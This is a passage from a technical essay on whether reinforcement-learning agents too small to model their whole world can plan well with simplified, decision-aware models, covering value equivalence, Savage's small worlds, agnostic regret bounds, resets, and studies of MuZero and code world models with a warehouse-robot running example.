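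A natural remedy is to add a parity variable to the small model, which records whether an odd or even number of lights are on. The model then has four states and (4 − 1) × 4 × 2 = 24 free probabilities. Whether it is correct depends on how the lights change.

If exactly one light switches at each step, the parity always flips, and the robot does not need to know which light switched. The model also works if each light switches independently with probability 0.1, because the parity then flips with probability (1 − 0.8¹⁰)/2, or about 0.45, whatever the current pattern.

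But suppose the lights count upwards in binary. The pattern 0000000000 changes to 0000000001, so the number of lights on goes from zero to one. The pattern 0000000101 changes to 0000000110, so the number stays at two. Both patterns start with an even number of lights on, so a model that records only parity can't distinguish them, even though the robot should wait in the first case and fetch in the second.

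The designer could record whether the *next* number will be even, which would settle the immediate decision. But the model would then have to predict how this new variable changes, which raises the same difficulty. No two of the 1,024 patterns lead to the same future sequence of odd and even numbers, so an exact model of the parity has to keep all ten bits, even though only one affects the robot's success.

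The general condition concerns which states a model may group together. A model of the groups is exact if, for any two states s and t in the same group and for every action a,

r(s, a) = r(t, a), and P(G|s, a) = P(G|t, a) for every group G,

where P(G|s, a) is the total probability that the next state belongs to G. Computer scientists call such a grouping a bisimulation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a properly value-equivalent model can contain errors that cancel out. Still, it shows how relevance spreads. The model needs the variables that affect reward, the variables that predict those, and so on until the list is complete.

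Value equivalence therefore still requires a kind of realizability, but only for a smaller world made up of whatever matters to the agent's choices and whatever is needed to predict those things. This world can be far smaller than the full one, as it was with the irrelevant lights, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will fit inside the agent. If success depends on a rival's plans, for example, the agent may have to model most of what the rival knows.

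### A state that the agent does not have

Grimm and colleagues (2020) assume that the agent has access to a "well-defined notion of state", though they note that agents generally have to construct their own from observations. An embedded agent has to construct its own state because it cannot observe or store the full state of its world.

Without a proper state, it may be unclear what a correct model would be. Suppose the robot can sense only whether it holds a parcel, and exactly one light switches at each step. The long-run success rate of its attempts to fetch then depends on how often it fetches. If the robot always fetches when its hands are empty, two in three attempts succeed, because each delivery leaves it at the right point in the cycle for the next attempt. If it tosses a coin each time to decide whether to fetch or wait, only half succeed. In general, a robot that fetches with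 probability q succeeds in a fraction 1/(2.5 − q) of its attempts.

So the robot's policy changes the number its model should contain, even though the robot doesn't affect the lights. If the agent's state leaves out something that matters, no single true Bellman operator exists on that state for the model to match.

### Allowing for some error

So far the model has had to be exact. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) replaces the equality with a tolerance ε. A model qualifies if, for every policy and function in the chosen sets, k applications of its Bellman operator give a result within ε of the true one in every state. If rewards and functions are bounded, every model qualifies for some finite ε, so every agent has an approximately equivalent model. The remaining question is how useful the guarantee is at that ε.

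An agent usually has to estimate the value functions it trains on. If the estimates are within δ of the true values, and the model is within ε for all policies, then the best policy according to the model loses at most

2(ε + 2γᵏδ) / (1 − γᵏ)

compared with the best policy in the real environment, from any starting state. With γ = 0.9, k = 1 and both errors equal to 0.1, this limit is 5.6. In the original warehouse, even a robot that starts with a parcel can expect only about 4.77 in total, so the limit gives it no protection. If the errors were still 0.1 after ten steps, the limit would fall to about 0.52, but errors tend to grow over ten steps.

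The bound is also looser when a model groups states that behave differently. Two light patterns both looked even to the robot, but the chance of a successful fetch is 0 in one and 0.8 in the other. If holding a parcel is worth 0.5 more than having empty hands, the expected discounted values after an attempt differ by 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A model that makes the same prediction for both patterns must be wrong by at least 0.18 for one of them. Even with perfect value estimates, the one-step bound on the loss is then at least 2 × 0.18/0.1 = 3.6, which is most of what the robot could earn. The actual loss may be much smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

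These bounds assume bounded rewards and a known state. The term ε is the largest error across all states, including those the agent rarely visits, and it must bound the error for every policy. The agent cannot calculate ε exactly without the true Bellman operator. So the guarantee requires a nearly correct model instead of a correct one, and it weakens as the best model within reach gets worse.

If the set of functions does not consist of value functions, the bound has another term, which measures how far the policies' value functions lie from combinations of the chosen functions. Adding functions shrinks this term but makes it harder to keep ε small. Grimm and colleagues tested this trade-off in the four-rooms grid. They limited the rank of the models, trained them on between one and about twenty random functions, and averaged the results over ten runs. Some of the smallest models led to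 better plans when trained on fewer functions. A very limited agent may therefore plan better if its model matches a few functions closely instead of many roughly.

### Compressing the world before planning

The designer in these examples chose what the model could leave out. In *Deciding What to Model*, Arumugam and Van Roy (2022) let the agent work this out as it learns. They consider an agent too limited to find even an exactly value-equivalent model, and use rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far a message can be compressed for a given loss of quality. Here the message is the true environment, and the loss of quality, or distortion, is the largest squared difference between the Bellman results of the true and simplified models across all states and all the chosen policies and functions.

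Their algorithm, value-equivalent sampling, repeats four steps in every episode:

1. The agent takes its posterior, the probabilities that it now gives to all candidates for the true environment.
2. It computes a rule for turning any candidate into a simplified model. The rule keeps as few bits of information about the true environment as possible while holding the expected distortion to at most D.
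3. It draws one candidate at random from the posterior and uses the rule to draw a simplified version of it.
4. It plans the best policy for the simplified model, follows that policy for the episode, and updates the posterior with what it observed.

Ordinary posterior sampling has no compression step, so the agent plans with the full candidate. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) gives an example in which this is wasteful. An agent acts in many environments at once, and the nth gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. With ordinary posterior sampling, the agent keeps trying to learn every environment, whereas with the new algorithm it can learn only the ones that matter. How much learning this avoids depends on the actual rewards. If each of 1,000 environments gave its maximum reward, the first ten would supply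 only about 39% of the total.

For K episodes of H steps each, with rewards between 0 and 1, the expected regret is at most

√(Γ K R(D)) + 2KH√D.

R(D) is the number of bits, measured at the start, that the simplified model must keep. Γ is an upper limit on the squared regret per episode divided by the information that the agent gains about the simplified model. The first term grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so its average per episode goes to zero. The second term allows for the regret caused by simplification, and its average per episode stays constant. For example, with H = 10 and D = 0.0001, it is 0.2 per episode, out of a possible reward of 10. Arumugam and Van Roy also derive a version for an agent that can acquire only a fixed number of bits. They assume that a finite Γ exists and leave the proof to future work.

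The bound holds for any prior, which may suggest that the prior need not include the truth. But the expected regret is an average over environments drawn from that same prior. If the prior gives the real environment a probability of zero, that environment contributes nothing to the average, and the agent can do arbitrarily badly in it without violating the bound. If the real environment has a prior probability w above zero, some protection remains. Regret is never negative, so

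w × (regret in the real environment) ≤ expected regret,

and the regret in the real environment is at most the bound divided by w. With w = 0.001, the price of 0.2 per episode becomes 200, although the agent can lose at most 10. A grain of truth is therefore necessary for this argument and may still be too little to be useful. Agnostic guarantees, which compare the agent with the best member of a class, do not have this dependence on a prior.

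Arumugam and Van Roy assume a known state space, so their prior can cover every possible reward and transition function. Such a prior makes the agent's task larger. The robot might plan with four probabilities, but its posterior would range over environments with more than eight million. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, a review by Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), makes the same division. It limits the information that passes from the agent's beliefs to its choices, but in its basic formulation the agent's inference about the environment is exact.

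The saving comes too late to help an embedded agent, because the agent has to evaluate full-sized hypotheses before it can compress them, and irreflexivity limits which hypotheses it can evaluate. Arumugam and Van Roy outline a version whose simplified models use a smaller set of states, but its regret bound is a conjecture, and it too starts by drawing a full environment from the posterior. They list representing the agent's uncertainty as the first obstacle to using the algorithm in practice, before computing the compression and planning in large environments.

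### Savage's small worlds

Bayesian decision theory faced a similar problem long before reinforcement learning did. In *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Leonard Savage (1972) imagines a person who makes a single decision about how to live, taking every possible state of the world into account. Nobody can do this, so people work with what he calls small worlds. A small world groups the states of the full, or "grand", world into coarser ones and treats uncertain outcomes as if they were fixed prizes. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) reports that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside a small world.

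In one of Savage's examples, a man named Jones considers buying a convertible. Its worth to him depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, even though the car looks like a definite prize. To put numbers on this, suppose the holiday has a probability of 0.5, and the convertible is worth 3 to Jones if he goes and 1 if he doesn't, or 2 on average. He can choose one of two tickets for the car. The first wins if he gets the holiday, and the second has a 0.6 probability of winning in a lottery draw.

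| Ticket wins if | Probability | Worth of the car in that case | True expected value | Expected value at the average worth of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones gets the holiday | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| The lottery draw comes out right | 0.6 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first ticket is better, but Jones will choose the second if he relies on the small world, in which the car is a prize with a fixed worth of 2. He will make this mistake even though his probabilities and the average are correct.

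Jones could also make the right choice with the wrong probability. If h and g are two prizes and h is better, the small-world probability of an event B that fits his true preferences is

Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P and the expectations E belong to the grand world. For the holiday, with the car as h and nothing as g, this gives 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75. Multiplying by the average worth of 2 gives 1.5, the correct value of the first ticket. Savage calls a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies all his postulates of rational choice, and a microcosm if its probabilities and utilities also agree with those of the grand world.

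A pseudo-microcosm has much in common with a value-equivalent model in reinforcement learning, although he does not make the comparison. Both can support correct choices with probabilities that don't match the world. But an agent could not use a pseudo-microcosm to avoid modelling the grand world. Q comes from preferences that already take the grand world into account, and an agent that builds a small world to find out what to prefer does not have those preferences yet.

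For a pseudo-microcosm to be a microcosm, the difference in worth between any two prizes f and f′ must not depend on which small-world event occurs:

E(f − f′ | B) = E(f − f′) for every event B with a probability above zero.

The convertible fails this test because the holiday changes its worth. Savage thought a lottery would normally pass, since the numbers drawn affect a person's life only through the prizes. The irrelevant ceiling lights are like the lottery numbers, and the lights whose parity matters are like the holiday.

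Savage admitted that the condition seems "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". He found some consolation in needing to check only two prizes of different worth in a pseudo-microcosm. They would pass automatically if each kept the same worth in every state of the grand world, but he conceded that even conceiving of such a prize means taking the grand world seriously. Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, give the example of a traveller for whom "arrived by plane" is an outcome. It cannot be an outcome in a state where the airline has cancelled the flight. They prove that Savage's theory can work with only two prizes of constant worth if it compares only acts with finitely many outcomes.

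Savage thought a pseudo-microcosm was unlikely to mislead anyone in practice, but he could not find a usable test to rule it out. The designer of a decision-aware model also needs such a test, and the failed attempt by Wang, Fan and Huang to estimate relevance from data suggests that one is still hard to find.

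## Can an agent be promised its own best policy without a true model?

A designer who cannot tell which parts of the world matter can still seek a weaker guarantee than matching the best policy in the whole environment. An agnostic guarantee compares the agent only with the best policy in a given class, such as the policies the agent can represent, and does not assume that any of the agent's models is true. If such a guarantee holds for an embedded agent, lacking a true model matters much less.

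### A bounded summary of the past

An agent with limited memory cannot base its choices on its whole history. It can keep an agent state, a summary that it updates at every step from the old summary z, its latest action a and its latest observation o:

z_{t+1} = f(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1})

The summary might be the last few frames of a video game, or one bit that records whether a robot holds a parcel. The agent's own policies are those that choose actions from the summary alone.

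An agent's best policy depends on which policies are allowed, so a guarantee about it is only as strong as the class of policies it covers. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, describe an endless row of cells where an agent chooses between two buttons. The correct button earns 1 and moves the agent forward, while the wrong one loses 1 and sends it back to the start. One button is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with widening gaps, and the other is correct everywhere else. The agent sees only its cell's colour, which is one of two. With γ = 0.9, the best fixed rule for choosing a button by colour earns about 4.0. A policy that ignores colour and chooses by time step earns 10, the maximum, but it needs a clock, which the agent's summary doesn't contain.

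### A regret bound that ignores the size of the world

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, analyse an agent that keeps one estimated value for each pair of agent state and action. It always picks the action with the highest estimate, and it explores because its estimates start high and include a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. The environment may depend on the whole history in any way, and it never restarts. Their bound holds in each environment separately, whereas the bound for value-equivalent sampling holds only on average over a prior.

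The bound depends on two new quantities. The reward averaging time of a policy π is the smallest τ such that

|average reward over T steps from history h − long-run average reward| ≤ τ/T

for every history h and every T. Distortion, Δ, measures what the summary loses. It is the largest difference in an action's optimal value between two histories that lead to the same agent state, over all planning horizons of τ or longer. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent's regret after T steps, compared with any policy whose averaging time is at most τ, is at most

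(120√(SA log(2T²)) + 5τ) T^(4/5) + 3ΔT + (54SA + 18 log T) T^(1/5) + 2τ⁵.

S is the number of agent states and A is the number of actions. The number of world states does not appear, which is remarkable for an agent far smaller than its world. Averaged per step, every term except 3Δ shrinks to zero. The benchmark includes policies that the agent cannot represent, but the agent may stay 3Δ per step below even the best policy it can represent.

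Dong and colleagues illustrate the agent with a service station. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 and takes one step, while slow service is free and finishes with probability 1/2 at each step. If the last twelve customers were all served in one step, a new customer arrives at every step. Otherwise one arrives about every ten steps. Always serving slowly earns about $0.09 per step, and always serving fast earns $0.50. The agent state records only whether a customer is present, yet in simulations the agent learned to serve faster. Two simpler agents never did, because serving fast slightly more often does not improve the station's reputation.

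The bound doesn't explain this success. An empty station is in the same agent state whether its reputation is good or bad. If its reputation is bad, it has to serve twelve customers quickly to recover, which takes about 120 steps at a profit of $0.05 per step instead of $0.50. The two histories therefore differ in value by about $54 over a long horizon, so the bound of 3Δ allows a loss of more than $160 per step.

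The agent can lose at most 1 per step, but even with no distortion, two agent states and two actions, the bound on its loss stays above 1 per step for about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds predict performance poorly and value them for qualitative insight. The agent also took very long to improve with the theorem's schedule, and the simulations used faster ones.

### When is a summary good enough?

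Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning*, put conditions on the summary and its model. A summary is an information state if it is enough to predict the expected reward and its own next value, even if it can't predict observations. The parcel bit alone is an information state in the warehouse with irrelevant lights, which has the same structure as one of the paper's examples.

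In an approximate information state, the predicted reward may be off by ε and the predicted distribution of the next summary by δ. Subramanian and colleagues treat the world as a black box with inputs and outputs, and assume nothing about its hidden states. They prove that over T steps, an agent that plans with the summary loses at most 2α compared with the best policy that uses the whole history, where

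α = Σ (ε + ρ_t δ)

and the sum runs over the steps t. If δ is the sum of the absolute differences in probability, ρ_t is half the range of the model's values at the next step. For ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.02, α is at most 0.1 + 0.45, so the loss is at most 1.1 out of 10.

This is a strong benchmark, but ε and δ must hold after every possible history. When the parity of the lights matters, the best prediction from a summary containing only the parcel bit is a 0.4 probability of a successful fetch, halfway between the true chances of 0.8 and 0. This makes δ equal to 0.8 and the bound useless. The agent can learn a summary from data, but its data cover only the histories it has experienced. Like the tolerance in approximate value equivalence, δ measures how far the agent's model is from being correct about what matters.

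### Learning the best policy in a class

Agnostic reinforcement learning drops this condition too. The learner receives a class of policies Π and must return, with high probability, a policy π̂ with

V(π̂) ≥ max V(π) − ε,

where the maximum is over Π and V is the expected reward from the start. The class may consist entirely of poor policies, and the learner needs no model. In the standard setting the world restarts after every H steps, and the question is how many of these episodes the learner needs.

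The learner could try each policy separately, act at random and reuse the data for all policies, or learn the whole environment. These methods take a number of episodes roughly proportional to |Π|, A^H and the number of state–action pairs, respectively. For some classes, no method needs fewer episodes than the best of these three. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, ask which classes need fewer, and their answer uses a quantity called spanning capacity. This is the largest number of different state–action pairs that the policies in a class can together reach at a single step, over all steps and all deterministic environments.

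For example, suppose a robot makes a round of 20 stops and can either carry on or sound an alarm at each. Every policy in its class sounds the alarm in exactly one situation and carries on in all others, so if there are millions of situations, there are millions of policies. At the third stop, however, at most four pairs can occur. A robot that has not yet sounded the alarm can take either action, which gives two pairs. A robot that sounded it at the first or second stop can only carry on, which gives one pair for each of those stops. The maximum rises by one at each stop and reaches 21 at the last, so the spanning capacity is 21. For the class of all policies it can be 2²⁰, or about a million.

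Jia and colleagues prove that a learner needs at most about H × C × log|Π| / ε² samples, where C is the spanning capacity, if it has a simulator that lets it return to any state it has seen. Every learner needs at least about C/ε² samples, even if it can query states it has never visited. The upper bound comes close to the guarantee that an embedded agent needs, because it assumes nothing about the world's dynamics and has no distortion term.

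Without the simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues construct a policy class with a spanning capacity of 2^O(√H log H) for which any learner needs 2^Ω(H) episodes in some world to reach an accuracy of 2^(−√H), so the number of episodes grows faster than any polynomial in the spanning capacity. That world presents a combination lock in each episode, drawn at random from an enormous number of them. On a small fraction of the locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward from 1/2 to 3/4. A simulator would let the learner try another sequence on the same lock, but without one it almost never meets the same lock twice.

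Some classes avoid this problem. If every policy differs from a small core of policies at only a few states, the learner can reuse data from the core to evaluate the rest. The alarm class has this property because its core can consist of 20 policies that each sound the alarm at one stop regardless of the situation.

### The policy emulator

Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, study how much stronger access to the environment can help. They first let the learner test any action in any state. They also assume that some distribution over states gives reasonable weight to everything the policies reach, and that the policy class contains an improvement on each of its policies. Deterministic learners that return a policy from the class can still need 2^Ω(H) samples, because they cannot find the states worth testing.

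In a second result, the learner can start episodes from a distribution that covers the relevant states, but the class need not contain an optimal policy. Exponentially many samples can again be necessary. In the hard example, a quarter of the starts are in good states, a quarter are in decoys that the agent could never reach from the real start, and half are in dead ends. The right sequence earns 1 from the good states, 0 from the decoys and 1/2 on average from the dead ends, which gives

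¼ × 1 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × ½ = ½.

Every other sequence also averages 1/2, so these starts reveal nothing about which one is right.

Learning becomes feasible when the learner has both this distribution and the ability to return to states it has seen, a combination that Krishnamurthy and colleagues call hybrid resets. Their proof covers worlds with a few hidden states in which each observation can come from only one of them, although the learner does not know which. The starting distribution must also give enough weight to every possible next observation. The algorithm builds a policy emulator, a small model with values V̂ such that

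|V(π) − V̂(π)| ≤ ε for every π in Π.

The learner then returns the policy π̂ that is best in the emulator. If π* is the best policy in the class,

V(π̂) ≥ V̂(π̂) − ε ≥ V̂(π*) − ε ≥ V(π*) − 2ε.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues call the emulator a "minimal object" for policy learning and relate it to uniform convergence, an idea from statistics. It is also a decision-aware model in the purest sense, because its states and transitions can be fictional as long as it gives each policy nearly the right value from the start. A properly value-equivalent model must give each policy the right value in every state.

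The emulator is also undemanding in size. Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that one of bounded size exists for every environment that a suitable starting distribution covers. The difficulty lies in building it. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, and to decide where an action leads, it returns to the resulting observation many times, runs test policies from there, and looks for sampled observations with similar values. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it needs up to

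C⁴S²⁴A³⁰H³⁹/ε¹⁸

samples, where C measures how well the starting distribution covers the world and S is the number of hidden states. With C = 1, two hidden states, two actions, two steps and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁴⁶. The bound is polynomial, which is what the theory asks for, but it is no use to a working robot.

### Who resets the world?

| Access | What the learner can do | What it can achieve |
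|---|---|---|
| Online episodes | Restart from the usual start | May need superpolynomially many episodes, even with a small spanning capacity |
| Local simulator | Also return to any state it has seen | Needs samples roughly in proportion to the spanning capacity |
| Reset distribution | Restart from the usual start or from a given spread of states | May need exponentially many samples |
| Hybrid resets | All of the above | Needs polynomially many samples in the worlds described above |
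| Single stream | Never restart | Dong and colleagues' bound, with its distortion term |

An embedded agent has only a single stream of experience. A reset must restore everything except what the learner has recorded, but an embedded agent's records are part of the world. Staff can carry a warehouse robot back to its dock and refill the shelves, but the staff will remember what it did, and its battery will be older. A trading program can replay yesterday's prices, but the recorded prices won't react to its new orders. Some tasks come close to having resets. If one delivery doesn't affect the next, the robot can treat each delivery as an episode.

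A designer could give the agent a simulator, which allows every kind of reset. The guarantee would then hold for the simulated world. It would carry over to the real world only if the simulator were already a policy emulator, meaning that it gave the agent's policies roughly the values they have in the real world.

### Mistakes that the agent cannot undo

Suppose a warehouse has an open stairwell, and a robot that falls in never earns anything again. A careful policy that avoids the stairwell earns 0.5 per step. Dong and colleagues' averaging time, τ, has to hold from every history, including those in which the robot has already fallen. From those histories, the careful policy's average stays 0.5 below its usual level forever, so τ would have to be at least 0.5T for every T, which no finite τ can satisfy. Only policies that earn nothing in the long run have a finite averaging time. The regret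 bound still holds, but it compares the agent only with those policies. The agent's optimism about untried actions also makes it likely to fall in.

A better algorithm cannot remove this problem. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors without knowing which is good. Behind the good door it earns 1 per step for ever, and behind the other it earns nothing and can never leave. The policy class contains only "left" and "right". With resets, the agent can try both doors and then choose correctly. Without resets, an agent that picks left with probability p has an expected loss per step of 1 − p if the left door is good and p if the right door is good. In at least one of these cases, it loses at least 1/2 per step for ever. So no learner, whatever its memory or compute, can be sure of approaching the better policy's performance in a single life, even when there are only two policies.

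The designer could instead compare the agent only with what its policies could earn from its present situation. An agent behind the wrong door would then have no regret, because every policy earns nothing there, but this guarantee would not help it. To choose well, the agent needs information about the doors before it opens one, and it has to trust that information without testing it.

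## What happens when the policies or the goal change?

The guarantees for value-equivalent models cover a fixed set of policies and a fixed reward. A learning agent soon departs from both, because its policy changes as it improves and its owner may give it a new task. A complete and correct model would still work after both changes because it describes what each action does regardless of the goal, whereas a decision-aware model lacks some of that information.

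### One missing policy

Grimm and colleagues warned that a policy left out of the set could be the only optimal one, and a small example shows how much reward an agent can lose as a result. Suppose a robot holding a parcel stands at a near dock. It can hand the parcel over there for a reward of 1, or spend one step carrying it to a far dock, where it can hand it over for 10 or drop it for a reward of 0. The task ends when the parcel is gone, and γ is 0.9. The robot's model is correct except that it predicts that a parcel carried away from the near dock is lost.

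| At the near dock | At the far dock | True value from the near dock | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over | Hand over | 1 | 1 |
| Hand over | Drop | 1 | 1 |
| Carry on | Drop | 0 | 0 |
| Carry on | Hand over | 9 | 0 |

The model gives all four policies the right value from the far dock. It is therefore properly value equivalent for the first three policies and wrong only about the fourth, which is the only optimal one. A robot that plans with this model hands the parcel over at the near dock and earns 1 instead of 9.

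The robot could end up with this model after trying the first three policies from both docks. A model trained on the same data to predict the next state would do better. The third policy shows that carrying the parcel leads to the far dock, and the first shows that handing it over there earns 10, so the planner could work out the value of the fourth policy without trying it. A training loss based on each policy's own value doesn't capture this, because a lost parcel and a dropped one both have a value of zero.

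One-step value equivalence seems to need far fewer policies. One for each action is enough, because a model that gives the right result for each action also gives it for every mixture of actions. But the result is guaranteed only for the functions in the chosen set. The robot's model passes the test on any function that gives the far dock a value of zero. It fails on the first policy's value function, which is 10 at the far dock, because carrying the parcel is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the world and 0 in the model.

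In this case a designer could catch the error by testing every action on the value functions of the policies already tried, which is enough to find the next improvement. But the improved policy has its own value function, and the model may be wrong on that one too, so the designer has to keep adding value functions as the agent learns.

### How well does MuZero's model evaluate other policies?

MuZero trains its model on the policies it has followed so far, and the known bound on its value error covers only the current policy. *What model does MuZero learn?* tests how far the model's accuracy extends, using 30 agents trained on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. The tasks had no randomness, so each sequence of actions from a given state had one true result. The paper compares the discounted reward that the model predicted for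 a sequence with the discounted reward the agent would really receive.

Even for the agent's own policy, the error was close to zero only over short horizons. It grew as the horizon approached the number of steps used in training (ten in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four in the other tasks, by how likely the agent was to choose it. In all three tasks, the model made larger errors on less likely sequences.

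They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the policies that the same agents followed later. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander but less evident in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. If an early model undervalues a better policy, planning for longer with that model will not find it.

To test planning directly, the researchers had the search start by treating all actions as equally promising and replaced MuZero's learned value estimates with random play inside the model. In Cart Pole, this search worked somewhat, but much less well than the same search with the true rules. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, it failed completely.

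MuZero normally avoids such failures because its search is not free. At each point in the search it tries the action a with the highest

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is the action's estimated value, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions, and c is a number that changes slowly with N. P(a) is the policy prior, the probability that a trained network gives to the action before the search begins. If all the estimated values are equal, the search tries an action with a prior of 0.9 about 90 times before it first tries one with a prior of 0.01.

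MuZero trains the prior to imitate its own past choices, so the prior keeps the search among actions for which the model has plenty of data. In Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps, the model's value errors were smaller on paths searched with the prior than on those searched without it. The prior therefore hides the model's weakness but also limits what planning can discover. With the prior restored, planning with the learned model beat the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by less than planning with the true rules did. It did not beat the prior in Breakout.

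These searches still lacked MuZero's value network. With the network included, planning did substantially better than the prior alone throughout training, but the study does not establish how much of that benefit comes from the model.

De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, found that the hidden states MuZero predicts can drift away from those it computes from real observations, and proposed two additions to the training loss to stabilise them. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports the same gradual loss of accuracy in small-board Go, Gomoku and three Atari games, but finds that planning corrects enough of it to keep MuZero playing well. This is reassuring for an agent that stays close to the policies it trained on, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would work for a very different policy.

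The paper on the free search tests suggests that losses which also reconstruct observations may generalise better when data are scarce, because they give the model more to learn from. It reports no test of this, but the example of the two docks shows how it could happen.

### A rule that the data never touched

Both kinds of loss fail if the agent's data contain no evidence of a rule that matters. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies code world models, which are simulators that a language model writes as ordinary programs and a planner uses to search for good actions. The usual acceptance test is whether the program reproduces a sample of real transitions.

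In one experiment, a cart moves along a line with a small reward on the left and a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large reward. If the sample contains no collision, a program without the wall reproduces the sample perfectly. The planner then drives the cart to the right because the program predicts that it will pass through the wall. The cart got stuck at the wall in every episode and lost almost all the reward it could have earned by going left.

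If a random run hits the wall with probability r, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is exactly

(1 − r)^N.

Moving the wall from position 2 to position 10 lowered r from 0.317 to 0.0024. A sample of 100 runs would almost certainly include a collision with the nearer wall, but 79% of such samples would include no collision with the farther one.

Aguilar Martín concludes that reweighting a loss cannot recover a rule from data in which the rule never came into play. A world with the wall and a world without it would have produced the same data, so any loss computed from that data gives models of both worlds the same score. This includes value-aware losses, because knowing that collisions are important does not help if the data contain none.

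The missing rule can come from elsewhere, such as a written specification or the language model's prior knowledge. When the sample included contact with the cart's wall, or with a similar stop on a pendulum, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. In four of the other six, the program included the real stop and an invented one that was consistent with the data. The same models never recovered a rule about a two-dimensional region in 156 attempts. Stronger models may well do better there, but no model can infer the wall from a sample without collisions.

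Planning makes such gaps more dangerous than their rarity suggests. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), a companion study of discrete games, explains that a planner steers toward states where its model wrongly predicts a high return. In the cart experiment, Aguilar Martín could prove that the acceptance test would catch smooth errors of the wall's size in one region, but only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries fell there. The companion study recommends testing models on the situations that competent play reaches. An embedded agent can do this only by entering those situations, which is dangerous if its model has missed a hazard such as an open stairwell.

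Aguilar Martín designed all the test worlds around a rare rule, so they do not show how often real models have such gaps.

### When the lights start to cost money

A new goal can make a model inadequate even if the world and the data stay the same. In the original warehouse, the ten ceiling lights had no effect on the reward, and the robot could plan with four probabilities about the parcel. Suppose the owner now subtracts 1 from the reward for every step that a particular light is on. A sensor turns this light on whenever the robot fetches and off whenever it delivers.

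The four probabilities are still correct, but the small model has no variable for the light, so the robot cannot express the new goal in it. A full-sized model can be worse, because a properly value-equivalent model may give irrelevant variables any behaviour. Suppose the light never changes in the robot's model. The robot starts with empty hands and the light off, and considers its old policy of fetching and delivering.

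| Policy | Value in the model | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch with empty hands, otherwise deliver | 4.19 | −1.05 |
| Always choose "deliver", which does nothing with empty hands | 0 | 0 |

The robot should stop working, but its model supports carrying on. It could repair the model if it had kept its raw observations of the light, but an agent with little memory may have kept only what its old goal required. A milder form of the same problem arose in Wang, Fan and Huang's grid world, when they changed the task and noise in the colour began to matter.

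### What an agent needs for many goals

The more goals an agent has to serve, the less its model can leave out. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that if an agent has to serve a broad enough family of goals, its choices contain an approximate model of the whole environment.

A goal here is a sequence of conditions, such as "reach the shelf, then fetch, then hold a parcel at the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent chooses its actions based on the goal it is given, and for every goal of depth n or less, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

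The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices between bets on its own success. To find the probability that fetching works, someone could ask the robot to make ten attempts and choose in advance, by its first action, whether to aim for at most k successes or more than k. If the true probability is 0.8, the chance of more than 7 successes is 0.68, and the chance of more than 8 is only 0.38. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than k" for every k up to 7 and switches at 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10, or 0.8. The same method works for every transition in the environment, and more attempts give finer estimates.

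If P is a transition probability and P̂ is the estimate obtained from the agent's choices, the theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.8, this gives the following limits on the error:

| Depth of the goals | Agent with δ = 0.1 | Agent with δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it maintains its success rate on deep enough goals. The theorem gives no information at depth 1. Richens and colleagues separately prove that an agent can be optimal for goals about the next step while its choices place no useful limit on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know only which of two actions is more likely to work, which doesn't determine either probability.

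Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error of the extracted model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had learned to handle.

The theorem of Richens and colleagues limits how much information a value-equivalent model can leave out, though they do not discuss value equivalence. If a decision-aware model is good enough to plan for all these goals, the transition probabilities can be worked out from the resulting choices, so the model must contain them in some form. An agent too small to hold that much information cannot be good at all the goals, whatever training loss it uses.

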